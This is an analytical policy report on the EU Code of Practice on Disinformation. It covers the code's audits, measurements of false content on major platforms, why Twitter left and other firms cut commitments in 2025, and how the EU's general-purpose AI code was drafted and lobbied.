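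The independent audits that came with the code's DSA status are only now being published. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* says the audits first covered the disinformation code in their third cycle, for 2025–2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) wrote on 1 December 2026 that companies had not yet published all of that year's documents. It is therefore too early to say what the auditors concluded overall about the code.

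The earlier audits give some idea of what to expect. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (DSA Observatory, 2025) reviewed all nineteen reports from the first cycle and found that auditors looked mainly at procedure when examining the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. They checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure. Most of their opinions on these duties were positive, some with comments, and only X received any negative ones. In four cases the auditors declined to give an opinion because the Commission was already investigating the company.

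An audit of this kind could confirm that Facebook has a labelling policy and applies it, but not whether the labels reduce the spread of false claims. But auditors can go further. In 2026 the firm FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age verification and found the platform non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. That finding concerned a statutory duty that the Commission had spelled out in guidelines. Many of the disinformation code's measures are specific enough to test in the same way. For example, an auditor could check whether a platform has agreements with fact-checkers in every member state.

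### How much disinformation circulates

The signatories missed their deadline for the first structural indicators of how much disinformation people were seeing, and Mündges and Park found the promise still unfulfilled in 2024. The company TrustLab had run a pilot in three countries, but it measured how much false content came up in searches for disinformation keywords. It did not measure false content in the feeds that platforms choose for people, which is where most people see it.

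A group led by Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, has since measured exposure more directly, in spring and October 2025. For the October measurement, reported in *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), the group collected about 3.3 million posts in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They used a language model to discard irrelevant posts, then drew 500 for each platform in each country. A post with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers classified the sampled posts, counting false or misleading claims whether or not the author meant to deceive.

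| Service | False or misleading, spring 2025 | False or misleading, October 2025 | October 2025, with abusive and borderline posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25% | 43% |
| Facebook | 13% | 15% | 34% |
| YouTube | 8.5% | 12% | 27% |
| X | 11% | 11% | 32% |
| Instagram | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1% | 4% |

The spring figures for Facebook and LinkedIn come from Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*. All the percentages are approximate and apply only to widely viewed posts on contested public topics, so they do not mean that a quarter of everything on TikTok is false. The researchers found the posts with keywords. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants", and the rest were ambiguous or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". A different list would have given different percentages. The comparison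 between services is more informative than any single figure, although the researchers had to collect data in different ways on different platforms. Only LinkedIn supplied the random sample of posts they had requested under the DSA, while TikTok and YouTube gave access to their APIs.

The results show that a platform's reporting grade is a poor guide to what its users see. TikTok had some of EDMO's best marks but the highest share of false posts. Microsoft's LinkedIn had the worst marks and the lowest share, which supports Microsoft's argument about risk. X, which is no longer a signatory, had a lower share than Facebook. These results do not show that the code failed, because the services differ in their users and formats and nobody took a comparable measurement before 2022.

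TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, but Scott and Jahangir noted that it was unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. In October 2025, Science Feedback found that AI-generated material made up 24% of the false or misleading posts in its TikTok sample. Across all six services in the study, only 16.5% of such AI-generated posts carried a visible label.

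Its findings on money concern Commitment 1, which EDMO did not examine. On YouTube, 81% of eligible channels that repeatedly spread misinformation appeared to earn advertising revenue, compared with 90% of eligible credible channels. On Facebook the figures were 22% and 51%. The project was funded by the European Media and Information Fund, whose largest known corporate backer is YouTube's owner, Google, which contributes €25 million over five years. The project still published unfavourable findings about YouTube. The researchers had to infer these figures because no platform would share its monetisation records, and they could not produce any for the other four services.

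## Why did platforms leave the disinformation code or drop parts of it?

Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023 without giving a public reason. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok stayed in, but in January 2025 they together dropped almost a third of what they had promised, a few months before auditors could start checking those promises. They had to explain their cuts in writing, and some of the explanations are much better than others.

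### Twitter's departure

Twitter signed the 2022 code shortly before Elon Musk bought the company. Early in 2023 it was the only major platform that failed to send a complete report. According to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023), the Commission found that the report had too little data and no commitment to empower fact-checkers. On 26 May the commissioner Thierry Breton announced on Twitter that the company had left the code. "You can run but you can't hide," he wrote (Hendrix, *Musk's Twitter Ditches EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, 2023), adding that his teams would be ready to enforce the DSA from 25 August.

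*E.U. official says Twitter abandons bloc's voluntary pact against disinformation* (Associated Press, 2023) includes no response from Twitter except the automated reply it was sending to most journalists at the time. The code requires a signatory to explain why it drops a single measure, but one that leaves altogether only has to notify the task-force, according to the preamble on the Transparency Centre website.

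When Twitter (soon renamed X) left the code, it stopped submitting six-monthly reports, and auditors would have none of its commitments under the code to check. Its duties under the DSA stayed the same. Breton said fighting disinformation would soon be a "legal obligation", which was slightly imprecise because the DSA leaves platforms some choice in how they reduce systemic risks.

The Commission opened an investigation of X under the DSA in December 2023. It covers X's efforts against disinformation, according to the Daily Tribune's *Facebook, TikTok step up EU disinformation fight, X remains uncommitted* (2025). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, over misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. It left the inquiry into disinformation open. X would have owed users and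 researchers the same duties as a signatory, so the fine was not a penalty for leaving the code. Staying in the code did not shield platforms from scrutiny either. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* noted in January 2025 that the Commission was already targeting several of the remaining platforms for various breaches of the DSA.

In January 2025, X joined most large platforms in signing another EU code, on illegal hate speech, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. That code covers content that is already illegal, so signing it may have seemed a smaller concession than signing the disinformation code.

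### What the other platforms cut in January 2025

The Commission published the remaining platforms' new subscription documents on 22 January 2025. The cuts came all at once because, under the preamble, a company that wanted to change its promises before the code gained its DSA status had to submit a revised list with its request for that status.

*Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, a policy brief by Democracy Reporting International, which has itself signed the code, compares what 11 services accepted in 2022 and 2025. Each service could accept up to 132 items, consisting of the 128 measures and the four commitments that have no measures. The average number accepted per service fell 31%, from 76.8 in 2022 to 52.8 in 2025. The table gives totals by company, counting each item a service accepts as one subscription.

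| Company | Services | 2022 | 2025 | Dropped | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | 122 | 55% |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | 61 | 28% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | 42 | 37% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | 39 | 13% |
| All | 11 services | 845 | 581 | 264 | 31% |

The fact-checking chapter lost the largest share of its subscriptions, 64%. The political advertising chapter lost more subscriptions in total, 58 compared with 47 for fact-checking. The chapter on researchers lost 43.

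These totals weight every item equally. A promise to deliver a first report, which expired in 2023, counts as much as a promise to work with fact-checkers. If a company with four services drops a promise, the totals can count it four times, however many people use each service. Many items also only concern running the code, such as its website, task force and reports. These make up more than half of what the services still accept, and without them the fall is 44%.

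Counting promises also can't show whether a company changed what it does. Meta dropped some measures but said it would keep the policies behind them. Google could withdraw YouTube from the fact-checking chapter without changing much because, as EFCSN had found, YouTube had never integrated fact-checkers' work.

### How well do the reasons hold up?

Microsoft argued mainly that the risk was low. LinkedIn (2025) wrote that its members post under their real names in front of colleagues and employers, and that its risk assessments rated the relevant "residual risks" as "Low". It therefore considered the measures on cooperation with fact-checkers disproportionate. But Democracy Reporting International found that LinkedIn's August 2024 risk assessment had called election misinformation "likely", its severity "critical" and the overall risk "high".

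The ratings may be compatible, because residual risk is what remains after a company has applied its safeguards. LinkedIn could have rated the risk high before applying them and low afterwards. However, LinkedIn listed work with "external fact-checkers" among those safeguards. If fact-checkers help keep the risk low, the low rating is a poor reason for refusing to promise to work with them.

LinkedIn seems to have little false content, judging by Science Feedback's measurements, but a post there can still do harm by spreading to other platforms. Democracy Reporting International cites a BBC report about a LinkedIn post on the fatal stabbings at a children's dance class in England in July 2024. The post falsely described the suspect as an illegal immigrant and went viral on other platforms before riots broke out.

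LinkedIn also argued that Commitment 31, on using fact-checkers' work, did not apply to the company because it removes disinformation instead of labelling it. But the commitment also covers using fact-checks in a platform's internal processes, and LinkedIn had described using them that way when reviewing election content.

Bing left the fact-checking chapter on the same grounds as LinkedIn. It also dropped nearly all the measures on manipulative behaviour, including cooperation against malicious deepfakes. Low risk does not easily explain that second decision, because the Commission had begun enforcement steps against Bing in 2024 over deepfakes and other dangers of generative AI.

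Google (2025) wrote that the fact-checking commitments were not "relevant, pertinent and practicable" for Search or YouTube, which is the code's own test for dropping a measure. It said both services offered "other methods" of judging accuracy but did not name them. In a letter quoted by Brussels Signal (2025), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told the Commission that integrating fact-checks "simply isn't appropriate or effective for our services".

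Google's claim that fact-checks were "not practicable" can't be right for Search, which was already displaying them when Google signed the form. Google may have had better grounds for calling them ineffective, but it offered no evidence in the form.

Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn also declined Measures 1.1 and 1.2, the core of the 2022 promise to defund disinformation. Meta (2025) wrote that it still enforced its policies but could not supply the required figures. TikTok (2025) hoped to accept both measures when feasible and was still collecting data for Measure 1.2. Google thought the wording could oblige it to take disproportionate steps. LinkedIn again cited its risk profile. Meta's reason suggests that the difficulty was sometimes the reporting rather than the policy.

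Google and TikTok withdrew from the whole chapter on political advertising because of their bans on such advertising. TikTok's ban was already in force, while Google's had not yet taken effect. A platform with a ban has no political advertisements to label, but it still has to decide what counts as political and catch advertisers who break the ban. LinkedIn also bans political advertising, yet it agreed to state its policy clearly and to let people report suspected violations. TikTok promised only to "endeavour" to keep publishing enforcement figures, although Democracy Reporting International had found political actors getting around the platform's ban during Romania's elections.

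Google was still selling political advertisements when it dropped these commitments. It planned to stop before new EU rules on them took effect in October 2025. Until then, it could keep selling them without any commitments about them under the code, including before Germany's federal election in February 2025.

The companies had a better case for dropping commitments that legislation was starting to cover. All of them withdrew from Commitment 27, to fund an independent body to vet researchers who need sensitive data. Google saw a conflict with Article 40 of the DSA, which has its own vetting system, and TikTok expected overlap with detailed rules that the Commission was preparing. Democracy Reporting International regretted the loss because EDMO had already begun work on such a body.

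But LinkedIn also dropped Commitment 26, on access to public data, where the code still adds to the law. According to Democracy Reporting International, reports under the code were the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied to each platform for public data under the DSA and how many it had turned down.

### TikTok's condition

TikTok kept eight fact-checking measures "on the condition that other Signatories providing similar services do likewise", arguing that a collective effort would work better. The condition also makes commercial sense. Fact-checkers cost money and warnings discourage sharing, so a platform may accept both only if its rivals do too.

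But TikTok did not define "similar services" or say who would decide whether they had met the condition. Google, which owns YouTube, had signed its withdrawal from the fact-checking chapter two days earlier, so if YouTube counts as a similar service, TikTok could have considered itself free of the promise from the start. If only Facebook and Instagram count, the promise depends on what Meta does.

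Meta kept nine fact-checking measures for each of those services, but its commitment was also uncertain. On 7 January it had announced that it would replace fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. According to Agence Europe, Meta warned in its new subscription document that it would "continue to evaluate the applicability of this chapter" to Facebook and Instagram.

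Only TikTok and Meta's services kept any fact-checking measures in the comparison, so every remaining promise in that chapter came with either TikTok's condition or Meta's warning. Democracy Reporting International thought TikTok would probably follow if Meta withdrew. TikTok's condition also complicates audits, because auditors have to establish whether the promise still applied before they can check whether TikTok kept it.

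### Why legal force can shrink a voluntary code

Before July 2025, a platform that broke a promise in the code mainly risked bad publicity. Yearly audits now make every promise more expensive, while the legal benefit of making one remains uncertain. A cautious company will therefore stay signed up to the promises it is sure it can prove it has met, and drop those that are vaguely worded or require figures it can't produce.

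Some of the companies' explanations fit this account. Meta declined two measures on fact-checks and warnings for users, and another on safe design, because they overlapped with the fact-checking chapter and would create "undue duplication and complexity for an audit". It said the policies would remain. But if Meta later leaves the fact-checking chapter, it will not be committed to the overlapping measures either.

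LinkedIn gave the fullest account of the problem. It wrote that auditors need explicit limits, while many promises depend on circumstances. To make the DSA's phrase "without undue delay" auditable, LinkedIn had to set one time limit for all cases, even though a natural disaster might justify a longer delay. It expected similar trouble with terms like "media literacy". It also complained that its auditor reported trivial lapses as failures, which management then had to address.

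The complaint about vague words is weak. Democracy Reporting International points out that the code's measures come with specific reporting requirements and are often easier to audit than the DSA itself. For example, a platform has to report how many times people saw its media literacy material. The Transparency Centre text also lets platforms give auditors their own benchmarks. Meta wrote in its form that it would do so, and LinkedIn could likewise have proposed its own definition of media literacy.

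The complaint about trivial lapses is stronger. If an auditor counts every small mistake as a failure, a company that makes 100 promises will probably have more failures than one that makes 50, even if the first company does more to reduce disinformation. Regulators who want ambitious promises therefore need auditors who can distinguish minor mistakes from serious breaches.

The companies had known for years that audits were coming. In Commitment 44 of the 2022 text, the largest platforms promised to pay for independent audits. TikTok marked that commitment as "removed from Code" in 2025, which explains why the code now has 43 commitments. No company had been through a DSA audit in 2022, but LinkedIn had by the time it complained about them in January 2025.

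If fear of audits caused the cuts, services outside the DSA should have made the fewest. WhatsApp and Messenger, which Democracy Reporting International described as outside the law's scope in principle, dropped only three measures each, but this is weak evidence because Meta cut relatively little from any of its services. Microsoft's and Google's advertising services, which the Commission had not designated as very large platforms, cut 57% and 39%.

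Politics may also have contributed. AllSides' *Google rejects EU fact-checking commitments for Search and YouTube* (2025) discussed Google's letter alongside American technology leaders' efforts to win over Donald Trump, then about to return to the presidency. His return may have made it easier to defy the Commission, but it doesn't explain the size of the cuts very well. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had just attacked EU rules as "censorship", yet Meta made the smallest cuts of the four companies.

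### Did the firms drop only what did not apply to them?

A more sympathetic reading is that the companies signed up to too many commitments in 2022 and cut their lists once those commitments had consequences. LinkedIn, for example, had shared a subscription document with Microsoft's other services and now wrote its own. Since earlier reports had so many gaps, a shorter list could be more useful than a long one if companies actually follow it.

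This explains part of what happened, but even if every cut on political advertising and research was justified, 163 of the 264 dropped subscriptions remain. They include 47 on fact-checking, 36 on help for users and 28 on advertising money. Some of these were irrelevant to the service concerned. In many other cases, the company argued that a measure was disproportionate or that the company lacked the data, not that the measure did not apply. LinkedIn made this distinction itself, marking some measures "N/A" and 30 others "No".

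EFCSN objects most to companies that abandon promises and still present themselves as signatories. It finds it unacceptable that they cite their participation as evidence that they comply with the law. This objection seems right for the chapters they have left, but ignoring the promises they still keep would be unfair.

Others object to the code itself on free-speech grounds. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, said governments should not stop adults from "accessing an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation", the Daily Tribune reported. The strongest form of this objection is Griffin's worry that officials could obtain restrictions on speech that no legislature has passed. The code's new legal status makes that worry more serious, because refusing to take part is now riskier.

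Democracy Reporting International replies that fact-checkers have never had the power to delete posts or control recommendations, since the platforms make those decisions. This is true, but it does not settle whether the Commission influences those decisions. The group also points to limits on speech such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial. This is a weaker answer because a parliament passed the ban and courts can review it.

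Still, free speech can't justify most of the January 2025 cuts. Giving researchers data or telling users who paid for an advertisement does not suppress anyone's opinion. Google, TikTok and LinkedIn did not cite free speech in their forms as a reason for declining any measure. LinkedIn said it would not label false posts because it deletes them, which restricts speech more than labelling does.

### The code in late 2026

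The Commission endorsed the code as part of the DSA system three weeks after publishing the reduced lists. An EU official conceded to journalists that if Meta wanted to withdraw from its commitments, "we cannot force them to stay".

Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were still reporting in March 2026, according to the European Commission, but they had not returned to their 2022 commitments. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) and LinkedIn's *Report March 2026* (2026) both rely on the subscription documents from January 2025. A later TikTok report also refers to its January 2025 document when explaining why the company did not accept Measure 1.1.

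Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU in October 2025, so the labelling commitments it had kept now apply to few ads. It has also asked the Oversight Board, a body it created to review its content decisions, for advice on expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. If Meta replaces fact-checkers in the EU as well, TikTok could invoke its condition.

For now, Meta and TikTok still work with fact-checkers in emergencies. In August 2026 they agreed with the Commission to set up a channel for flagging disinformation about a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, according to unnamed sources quoted by Politico and cited in Izvestia Ukraine's *Вдлада ЄС домовилася з TikTok та Meta спільно протидіяти дезінформаціі* (2026).

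New organisations are still joining the code. QuotaClimat, a French group that monitors climate coverage, signed in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation. It will attend the two yearly plenary meetings and join working groups on monitoring, elections and rapid response. Torrente (2026) explains in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* that the code is the only way for many civil society organisations to deal directly with the large platforms.

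## Who held the pen for the AI code, and how much access did the firms have?

Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the AI Office as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the AI code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Firms could comment on the drafts but had no formal say in the wording, whereas the signatories of the disinformation code had agreed on its text among themselves, with help from an honest broker they had hired. Model providers still had a large advantage over other participants because they could discuss the AI code with the chairs in closed workshops, while the others mostly had to rely on crowded online meetings and written comments.

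### The chairs and what they could decide

Zenner and Kutterer wrote in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* in August 2024 that the AI Office was modelling the process on the 2022 rewrite of the disinformation code, including the independent academic whom the Commission had "strong-armed" participants into appointing. Kai Zenner had worked on the AI Act negotiations for a member of the European Parliament. Zenner and Kutterer also wrote that the commissioner Thierry Breton had particularly pushed for a code, so the paper from France, Germany and Italy was probably not the only source of the idea.

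They expected the chairs to be powerful because the chairs would both write the drafts and run the meetings about them. They called the chairs "de facto pen holders" and thought the code's credibility would depend on the chairs' independence.

The AI Office picked the 13 from experts who had answered an open call. It looked for expertise and independence, and tried to balance countries and genders. Independence included an "absence of financial interests", according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The rule did not exclude former employees of AI developers, such as Alexander Zacherl, who had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

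| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical ways to reduce risk | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

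Most of the 13 drafters were academics, judging by the biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for work on deep learning. Schaake was a former member of the European Parliament, Peukert was a professor of copyright law, and Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute. Ten of the 13 came from EU countries, though many worked elsewhere, including three at Stanford. None worked for a model provider or for an organisation of authors or publishers, the two sides in the dispute over copyright.

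The chairs listed their principles in the opening pages of the third draft. Every measure had to be suitable and necessary for its purpose, without being too burdensome. Small companies should have simpler ways to comply. If a provider could show that a less burdensome method was at least as safe, the code should support it. Companies could appeal to any of these principles when they wanted lighter rules. But the chairs also wanted stricter measures for graver or more uncertain risks, and wording that was hard to get around, which gave them grounds to refuse.

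The drafters wrote that feedback had led to "substantial changes" and that they had drawn on the experience of both providers and working group members, among other things. They did not explain how they weighed a provider's comment against anyone else's, or list which requests they had accepted or turned down and why. An outsider can only infer this by comparing the drafts with what each side had asked for.

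The AI Act determined what the chairs could cover in the code, and they said they had been "principally guided" by it. They assumed that only a small number of models would carry systemic risk, and left it to the AI Office to clarify which companies the rules applied to. Only the AI Office and the AI Board could declare the code adequate.

Their greatest difficulty was probably lack of time. In March 2025, less than two months before the legal deadline, they conceded that the text was not yet as clear and coherent as they expected the final version to be. They wrote that they needed more time to deliberate, including among themselves.

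### From the first call to the third draft

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office calls for participants and opens a public consultation |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary, held online |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 30 March 2025 | Last day for written comments |
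| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline, which the drafters miss |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final code |

The consultation drew 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary. Participants included model developers, companies that build products on other firms' models, trade associations, copyright holders, campaigners and academics. Each could join one or more of the four working groups.

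In each round, the chairs published a draft, discussed it with the working groups and the providers, collected written comments and began the next version. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could speak in the meetings or send comments within two weeks. They sent 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

The first two drafts came out 35 days apart. If participants used their full two weeks to comment, the chairs had about three weeks to read several hundred submissions and rewrite the code, alongside their other jobs. They can't have given every comment much attention, so a company that could explain its problem to them in person had an advantage over an organisation whose objection was deep in a long survey response.

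As well as the firms, the chairs met representatives of the member states through the AI Board. The European Parliament also invited the chairs to a meeting in December 2024. Public bodies from around the world that work on AI risk could attend the plenary as observers.

### What the providers had and the others lacked

The AI Act gives providers a different role from other participants. Under Article 56(3), reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the AI Office "may invite all providers" of general-purpose models to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and the rest of industry "may support the process". The AI Office could therefore have drafted the code with the providers and national authorities and given everyone else a much smaller part.

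The Commission opened the plenary to all of them and gave providers additional meetings because, as the code's main addressees, providers would have to carry it out. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would lead the discussion with guiding questions, some of them drawn from the providers' consultation responses. The meetings followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The AI Office promised to write high-level minutes and share them with the whole plenary.

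The first of these workshops took place three weeks before the first draft came out, so providers could influence the chairs' thinking before there was a text to comment on. By the end of March 2025 the chairs had scheduled a fourth round.

The most detailed account of how the other participants fared is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German organisation LobbyControl in April 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying and relied partly on unnamed insiders, but they also quoted several participants by name and had seen confidential lobbying papers from Google and Microsoft. One named participant was the secretary general of the European Writers' Council, a federation of authors' organisations. The council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirms that she and a colleague spoke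 to the investigators, and calls the procedures flawed.

Participants in the working groups had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though unnamed sources claimed it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, and Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said they could respond to a speaker only with emojis. Some could get a speaking slot, but the deadline to apply could fall before they had seen the document under discussion.

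Finding allies was also hard. The writers' council asked for a full list of individual participants but did not receive one, so its secretary general wrote down the names that appeared on the screen and looked them up afterwards. Sources told the investigators that the other participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops.

Campaigners had asked from early on for their own workshop. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they got one only after the third draft, and van der Geest said they were by then told to expect only minor changes. An organisation with one or two people following the whole process had most to gain from an early meeting, when it could still have influenced the code's structure.

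The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim is difficult to reconcile with the Commission's own website, where it announced "dedicated workshops" for providers "in addition to their Plenary participation". It would have been more accurate for the Commission to acknowledge the providers' extra access and defend it.

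### Were the developers outnumbered?

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory thought only a superficial reading could support this, but Google was right about the numbers. The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. By the investigators' count, 15 American companies made up almost half of those invited to the provider workshops, which implies a little over 30 developers, or less than a tenth of the participants.

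When participants in the working groups vote on which questions the chairs should answer, a few companies with an unusual technical problem will be outvoted by a few hundred organisations with a shared grievance. Those companies might be the only ones who know that a proposed test can't be run as the draft describes, which is a good reason to hear them separately.

Developers were only one part of industry, however. The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy, calculated that civil society accounted for only 11% of participants and industry for nearly half. Industry here includes firms with opposing interests, since a publisher may want strict copyright rules and a company that builds on someone else's model may want more documentation from its developer. Developers such as Google could therefore be a small minority of participants, as campaigners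 were.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which civil society got a place that the AI Act did not require and providers got direct access to the chairs.

Meeting in private let companies speak somewhat more frankly, because the Chatham House rule protected them from being quoted in the press. But a provider was unlikely to reveal real trade secrets in front of some 30 competitors. The chairs could have heard the same explanations with a few independent specialists and campaigners there to question them.

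Even if the closed workshops were justified, the treatment of everyone else was harder to defend. Sending out minutes would have taken little effort and let other participants answer the companies' arguments. An early meeting with civil society would have taken the chairs about a day. If participants never received the minutes, as the investigators' sources claimed, the AI Office failed to provide the main safeguard it had offered when it announced the workshops.

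According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some civil society participants accused the AI Office of giving American companies privileged access, while others praised its inclusiveness but found that the pace of the process and the technical knowledge required kept people out. Large companies also struggled with the pace, but they had the staff to cope. One person at a non-profit told the investigators that the big technology firms had more people in their policy teams than all the civil society groups combined.

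### Leaving or staying

On 2 April 2025, three weeks after the third draft, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders left the process. It objected to "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and to the industry's influence, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said that the draft contained no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information and that "we have not been heard" (quoted in De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*).

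Bruttin complained mainly about the result. Reporters Without Borders could have had a fair hearing and still lost the argument, so its departure does not by itself prove that the process was unfair. But it was not alone in thinking that the draft differed from what the legislators intended. A week earlier, the members of the European Parliament who had led the negotiations on the AI Act had also protested about the draft's treatment of risks to democracy and fundamental rights.

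Other groups considered leaving but stayed. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission could use campaigners' presence to make the code look legitimate, but that the minimum requirements might fall further if they left. The Commission needed the main developers' signatures, but it was able to publish the code without Reporters Without Borders.

### The last months

After the comment period closed on 30 March, the chairs revised the text for more than three months, the longest interval in the process, without publishing another draft. The 2 May deadline passed, and Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* described the drafting as still controversial, after much criticism and intense lobbying by the large technology companies. The AI Office told participants to expect the text before the AI Act's duties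 began to apply in August.

Political pressure had been growing. In February 2025 Google criticised the code and Meta announced that it would not sign it. A week later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". In April the US government's mission to the EU objected to the code in a letter to the Commission. The chairs were formally independent, but they knew that the Commission would judge their work and that it wanted companies to sign the code.

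At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, alleged that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and had shown the latest version of the text only to them. If true, this would be a more serious inequality than the provider workshops, which the Commission had announced in advance and opened to European developers as well.

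The allegation appeared in an opinion article that gave no meeting dates and did not name the companies that saw the text. Paul Nemitz had until that year been a principal adviser at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act for The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, so both were well placed to hear about such meetings. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, also complained of a "closed-doors process conducted with industry" in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, but it may have meant the provider workshops, so this is weak confirmation.

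When the Commission published the code on 10 July, Virkkunen said, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs," and invited all providers to sign. The AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes her statement. People who believe that the firms captured the process could cite it in support, though by "stakeholders" she may have meant all the participants, not only the firms.

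CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, also complained the same day, in *AI Act* (2025), of months of delays and a "disproportionate burden" on providers. This suggests that the firms did not get everything they wanted, but a trade association has reason to complain about almost any new rule, so the complaint is weak evidence of how much they did get.

These last revisions mattered more than earlier ones because they were hard to correct. A member of the European Parliament later asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the AI Act on reporting energy consumption, arguing that the code exempted providers in some cases where the law did not. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that the European Ombudsman, who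 investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to clarify that position at a meeting by 20 March 2026. If the Commission is right, 13 unelected experts had the final say on the details, and any error in their text remains until someone updates the code.

### The consultants

The AI Office also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, to help run the process. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the chairs wrote the code, while the consultants managed relations with participants, prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting.

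All three had ties to model providers. Microsoft selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the code. Wavestone also worked with Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses. Accenture, which had bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members paid between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and could contribute to its research priorities.

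These ties don't show that anyone altered a summary to please a client. Summarising was the consultants' most sensitive task, because the chairs had so little time for hundreds of submissions. Someone who condenses ten pages from a publishers' association into a paragraph decides which objection the chairs will notice. How much this mattered depends on whether the chairs also read the originals, which is not known. Wavestone refused to tell the investigators what it had done for the AI Office, and Intellera and CEPS did not respond.

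Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has written about conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, told the investigators that having such ties "does not necessarily and automatically" amount to a conflict. He considered the arrangement legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. He thought it was important to know whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. The Commission had asked bidders to report conflicts of interest, but it did not answer the investigators' questions before they published.

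A similar problem arose when the disinformation code was rewritten, because the consultancy VVA ran the process and had platforms among its clients. The AI Office removed one source of dependence by paying its consultants itself, but they still worked for technology companies, perhaps because few consultancies that don't do so know enough about AI policy. The office could still have limited the consultants to scheduling and correspondence and had its own staff summarise the comments.

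Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 4 June 2025 that the Commission should have rejected consultancies with a commercial interest in the rules. Kroet noted in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Ombudsman had already warned in a 2020 case about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned.

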